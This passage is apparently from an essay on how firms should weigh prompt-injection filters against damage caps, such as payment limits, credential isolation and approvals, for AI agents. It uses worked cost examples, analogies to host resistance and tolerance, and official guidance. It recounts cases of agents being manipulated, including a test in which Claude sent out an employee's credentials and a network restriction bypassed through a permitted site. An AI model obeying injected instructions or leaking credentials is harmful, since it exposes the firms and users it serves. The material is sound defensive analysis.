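| Filter | $4,000 + $20 × A | 50 to 733 |
| Damage limit | $15,000 + $5 × A | 733 to 1,000 |
| Both | $19,000 + $1 × A | Above 1,000 |

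The last two rows tie because the example falls exactly on the boundary between them. At 10,000 attacks a month, both defences together cost $29,000, compared with $65,000 for the limit alone and $204,000 for the filter alone.

The company has to count attacks the same way as the test that measured the success rate. Anthropic reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, but 5% to 6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. If the company counts all of a persistent attacker's attempts as one attack, it needs the higher figure.

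The cheapest choice also depends on the size of the cap. With 1,000 attacks a month, it is the limit alone if the cap is below $250, both defences between $250 and $1,250, and the filter alone above that. These thresholds assume that the cap doesn't affect the number of approvals, but a lower cap would probably hold up more legitimate work. If cutting the cap to $100 raised the share of tasks needing approval from 3% to 4%, the limit's total cost would rise from $20,000 to $22,000.

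The ranking depends most on how long users spend on approvals. At $40 an hour, 50 cents per approval covers 45 seconds of a user's time. If each approval takes more than 57 seconds, the filter alone becomes the cheapest option. If the company could instead cut approvals by 84%, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's sandbox, the limit's total cost would fall to $7,400.

The company could also use a more resistant model. OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to resist social engineering better than people do, but warns that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. Suppose a better model costs one cent more per task and cuts the attack success rate to 0.2%. The company would pay $10,000 more for the model and lose $10,000 to attacks. The $20,000 total equals the cost of the damage limit, but this option doesn't require anyone to approve anything.

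### How each defence changes the value of the other

Each defence saves less money the better the other works. Without the damage limit, the filter prevents 16 losses of $5,000 each, or $80,000 a month. With the limit in place, those losses would have been $250 each, so the filter saves only $4,000, which equals the cost of its false positives. The limit saves $95,000 a month without the filter and $19,000 with it.

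Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, studied the same choice in ordinary computer security. They distinguish protection, such as a firewall, from "self-insurance", such as backups, which makes a loss smaller. Their loss formula has the same structure as the one given earlier. In one version of their model, costs rise in proportion to the amount bought, and either defence can reduce the loss to zero. A planner acting for everyone then never buys both, because enough of one leaves no loss for the other to reduce. Real defences rarely work that well, so a firm may have good reason to buy some of each.

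The company should then adjust the filter and the damage limit together. Without a damage limit, it could accept up to 2,500 wrongly blocked tasks for each loss the filter prevents, because a loss costs $5,000 and a wrongly blocked task costs $2. With the limit, it should accept no more than 125. The filter in the example blocks 2,000 tasks to prevent 16 losses, which is exactly 125 per loss.

Suppose a more lenient filter setting stops only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but wrongly blocks just 0.02% of legitimate tasks. Used alone, the lenient filter is a poor choice, with a total cost of $50,400. Combined with the damage limit, it costs $17,900, less than any option in the first table. A company that adds a damage limit should therefore check whether its filter is now too strict.

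### When a good filter doesn't replace a damage limit

The calculation so far uses averages, which hide the risk that many attacks succeed at once. All the company's customers rely on the same model and filter, so wording that gets past both could work against every customer. Suppose that in one month out of 250 all 1,000 attacks succeed, and in the other months none do. The average is still four a month, but the bad month costs $5 million, or $250,000 if each loss is capped at $250. A company with $1 million in reserve would survive that month only with the cap. A cap on each loss doesn't limit the number of losses, so a cap on total payments across all customers would help further.

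Grossklags and colleagues also model a "weakest link" case, where the least protected member determines everyone's safety, as when one weak password exposes a company's whole network. If each of 100 members independently has a 1% chance of neglecting protection, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. In their model, a slight doubt about a single member can lead all the others to give up on protection and just limit their own losses. Firms whose assistants exchange messages face a similar problem, because no firm controls how well the others' assistants resist manipulation.

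The damage limit can also fail, as Claude Cowork's network restrictions did when an attacker used a permitted site. If the cap fails in a share q of successful attacks, each of those costs the full $5,000, and the totals become

limit alone = $20,000 + $95,000 × q

both = $20,000 + $19,000 × q

At q = 10%, the cap alone costs $29,500 and the cap with the filter costs $21,900, so the filter is worth having again. Even with a 50% chance that attackers have already made the filter useless, the company should keep it if the cap fails in more than about 5% of successful attacks.

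A limit that depends on approval may fail far more often than that. Claude Code's users approved 93% of all prompts. If the email agent's customers approved dangerous requests at the same rate, the limit alone would cost about $108,000 a month, more than having no defence. The filter might also make customers less careful, because it would reduce the share of approval prompts that are dangerous from about one in 1,500 to about one in 7,500. For the largest losses, the company should use a cap that a customer can't lift with one click, even though some legitimate payments will then need another route.

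### Frequent and mild, or rare and severe

Biologists have asked when a host should invest in each defence. Restif and Koella (2004), in *Concurrent evolution of resistance and tolerance to pathogens*, modelled hosts that have fewer offspring when they invest in either one. Viitikko (2023), in *The Independent but Simultaneous Evolution of Host Resistance and Tolerance to Pathogens*, explains that in this model resistance helps infected hosts recover faster, and tolerance restores some of the fertility that infection takes away.

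Read and colleagues summarise the result as a prediction that frequent infection with mild effects favours tolerance, while rare infection with severe effects favours resistance. Viitikko reached similar conclusions with a different model, in which resistance reduces transmission and tolerance reduces deaths. Tolerance gives a host little benefit if it rarely encounters the disease, and resistance helps less when the disease is so widespread that the host will probably catch it anyway.

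The best mix also depends on how the drawbacks of each defence grow as it is strengthened. According to Pagán and García-Arenal, intermediate levels of both defences work best in the models when a defence's drawbacks and benefits don't grow in proportion to its strength. The lenient filter is an example, because it provides much of the protection with a tenth of the false positives.

Other details can change the prediction. In Viitikko's model, hosts facing a very deadly disease invest less in both defences but still favour resistance. In *Simultaneous evolution of host resistance and tolerance to parasitism*, Singh and Best (2021) found that faster recovery favours tolerance if infected hosts are sterile, but resistance if they can reproduce.

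For AI models, the prediction about severity is the less reliable of the two. Severe disease favours resistance in Restif and Koella's model, possibly because restored fertility is of little use to a host that soon dies. But a limit that caps losses saves more as the uncapped loss grows. In the worked example, the limit alone beats the filter alone once the average uncapped loss exceeds $4,000. The biological prediction fits better when a measure can recover only a fixed amount. If a measure recovered at most $4,750 per attack and each attack cost $50,000, the 20 successful attacks would still cost $905,000, while the filter would reduce the loss to $200,000.

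Three kinds of attack show where the prediction holds, again with invented figures.

**Spam-like injections.** Many web pages might contain instructions for an assistant to recommend a certain product. If an agent reads 100,000 such instructions a month, obeys 2% of them and does ten cents of harm each time, the loss is $200 a month. A filter that costs $4,000 a month in blocked work isn't worth it. The firm should tolerate these injections, in line with the biological prediction, and save its stricter checks for actions that could do more harm.

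**Theft of credentials.** Suppose there are 100 attempts a month to steal passwords or access keys, 2% succeed, and each theft costs $200,000. The firm does best to keep the credentials where the agent can't reach them, although the prediction favours resistance because these attacks are rare and severe. There is then nothing to steal, so even if staff have to do $20,000 of extra work by hand, this is much cheaper than the filter, which would reduce the monthly loss from $400,000 to $80,000 but add $4,000 for false positives. Anthropic takes this approach in Cowork, whose virtual machine gets only a token with limited powers for one session. Anthropic can cancel the token without cancelling the user's own access.

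**Requests for weapons help** are also rare and severe, but no cap can undo a dangerous answer. The prediction holds here, and the provider has to rely on resistance and on avoidance measures such as vetting users. Suppose a stricter filter costs legitimate users $100,000 a month. The filter would be worth that if it reduced the monthly chance of a $100 million disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a small change well, so the provider has to judge how much risk to accept.

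The prediction fails for credentials because the firm can remove the harm completely. The mix of resistance and tolerance should therefore depend more on whether anyone can cap the harm than on how frequent or severe the attacks are.

### When to use neither

The NCSC's David C advises that a language model may be a poor choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable. For some systems, the risk is unacceptable even with both resistance and tolerance.

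Suppose an agent can release a firm's $2 million payroll in one irreversible transfer. It faces ten attacks a month, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of losing the payroll within a year is about 1.2%, so the expected loss is about $24,000. If the agent saves $50,000 a year in staff time, it looks worthwhile on average. But if losing the payroll would bankrupt the firm, a 1.2% chance each year is probably too high.

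The firm could still automate most of the work. The model could prepare the payroll and flag unusual changes, while ordinary software checks the payments against approved records and a person releases them. The person would need to check those records independently, because a manipulated model could prepare a convincing but false payroll.

More recent official advice is also cautious. The NCSC and other national agencies co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In a summary republished by New Business, the NCSC advises starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage telling organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

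Followed strictly, this advice would rule out many useful agents. Anthropic argues that not using agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a whole team, and that this can justify more access if the developer can limit the damage. Even so, in April 2026 it decided that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage to release. It expected to release similar models more widely once defenders had strengthened important systems and its own safeguards had improved. A firm that decides not to use an agent can likewise reconsider when there is a reliable way to limit the damage.

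### A procedure for deciding

The NCSC published interim guidance on agents in August 2026. As Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains, it starts with how much autonomy an agent needs, before any technical controls, and warns against relying on the safety features built into the model. A firm could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether the agent should only make suggestions, act with a person's approval, or act alone. Give it no more autonomy than the job requires.
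2. For each tool, write down the worst that an attacker could do with it. If the firm couldn't survive that happening once, remove the tool, restrict it until the worst case is bearable, or don't use a language model for the job.
3. Add the damage limits that interrupt almost nobody, such as read-only access and backups the agent can't reach.
4. For each kind of attack, estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss. Compare the cost of a filter, a further damage limit, both and neither. If nothing can cap the harm, compare only ways to resist or avoid the attack.
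5. Repeat the calculation with a filter that stops nothing, and then with a damage limit that fails in 10% of successful attacks. Choose a mix that the firm can afford in either case.
6. Test the chosen mix on a copy of the data with planted attacks and ordinary work, then replace the estimates with the results.

In the worked example, the limit alone looks as good as the limit and filter together until the fifth step, which favours using both. Using both costs a total of $24,000 if the filter stops nothing and $21,900 if the limit fails in 10% of successful attacks. The limit alone could cost $29,500, and the filter alone $104,000.

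### Signs that the mix is failing

If the filter catches fewer attacks, attackers may have given up, or they may have learned to get past it. Regularly planting new attacks can help tell which has happened. The firm should also watch for failed tool calls. David C points out that attackers will probably need to refine their methods, so these failures can reveal an attack early.

Attackers who have adapted to a cap may leave a pattern in the payments. If the cap is $250 and the firm sees a growing number of payments between $240 and $250 to new accounts, it should check the total paid to each recipient and to groups of related accounts. A rise in losses that the cap doesn't cover, such as leaked client records, may mean attackers have changed targets.

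Approval prompts can stop working as a safeguard without any visible change in losses. If users approve dangerous requests planted as a test, or take two seconds over prompts that need a minute's reading, the firm should stop relying on those prompts to limit damage. Complaints, abandoned tasks and staff using unapproved tools suggest that the defences interrupt too much work. Staff who move to an unprotected assistant may leave the firm worse off than a more lenient filter would.

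A firm can also plant marked text to learn where its agents pick up material. After Anthropic's test in which Claude sent out an employee's credentials, staff shared the malicious prompt in an internal chat. Someone then noticed that some of the company's agents read that chat, so Anthropic added a distinctive string of characters to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. The bookkeeper's firm could put a similar string in a harmless test email. If the string later appears in the assistant's notes or outgoing messages, a real attacker's text could get there too.

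The estimates also go out of date when the model or its tools change. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can start behaving differently after a firm has approved it, whereas the firm can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it on a fixed version. A firm that connects its assistant to an outside service should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule, even if the firm hasn't changed anything itself.
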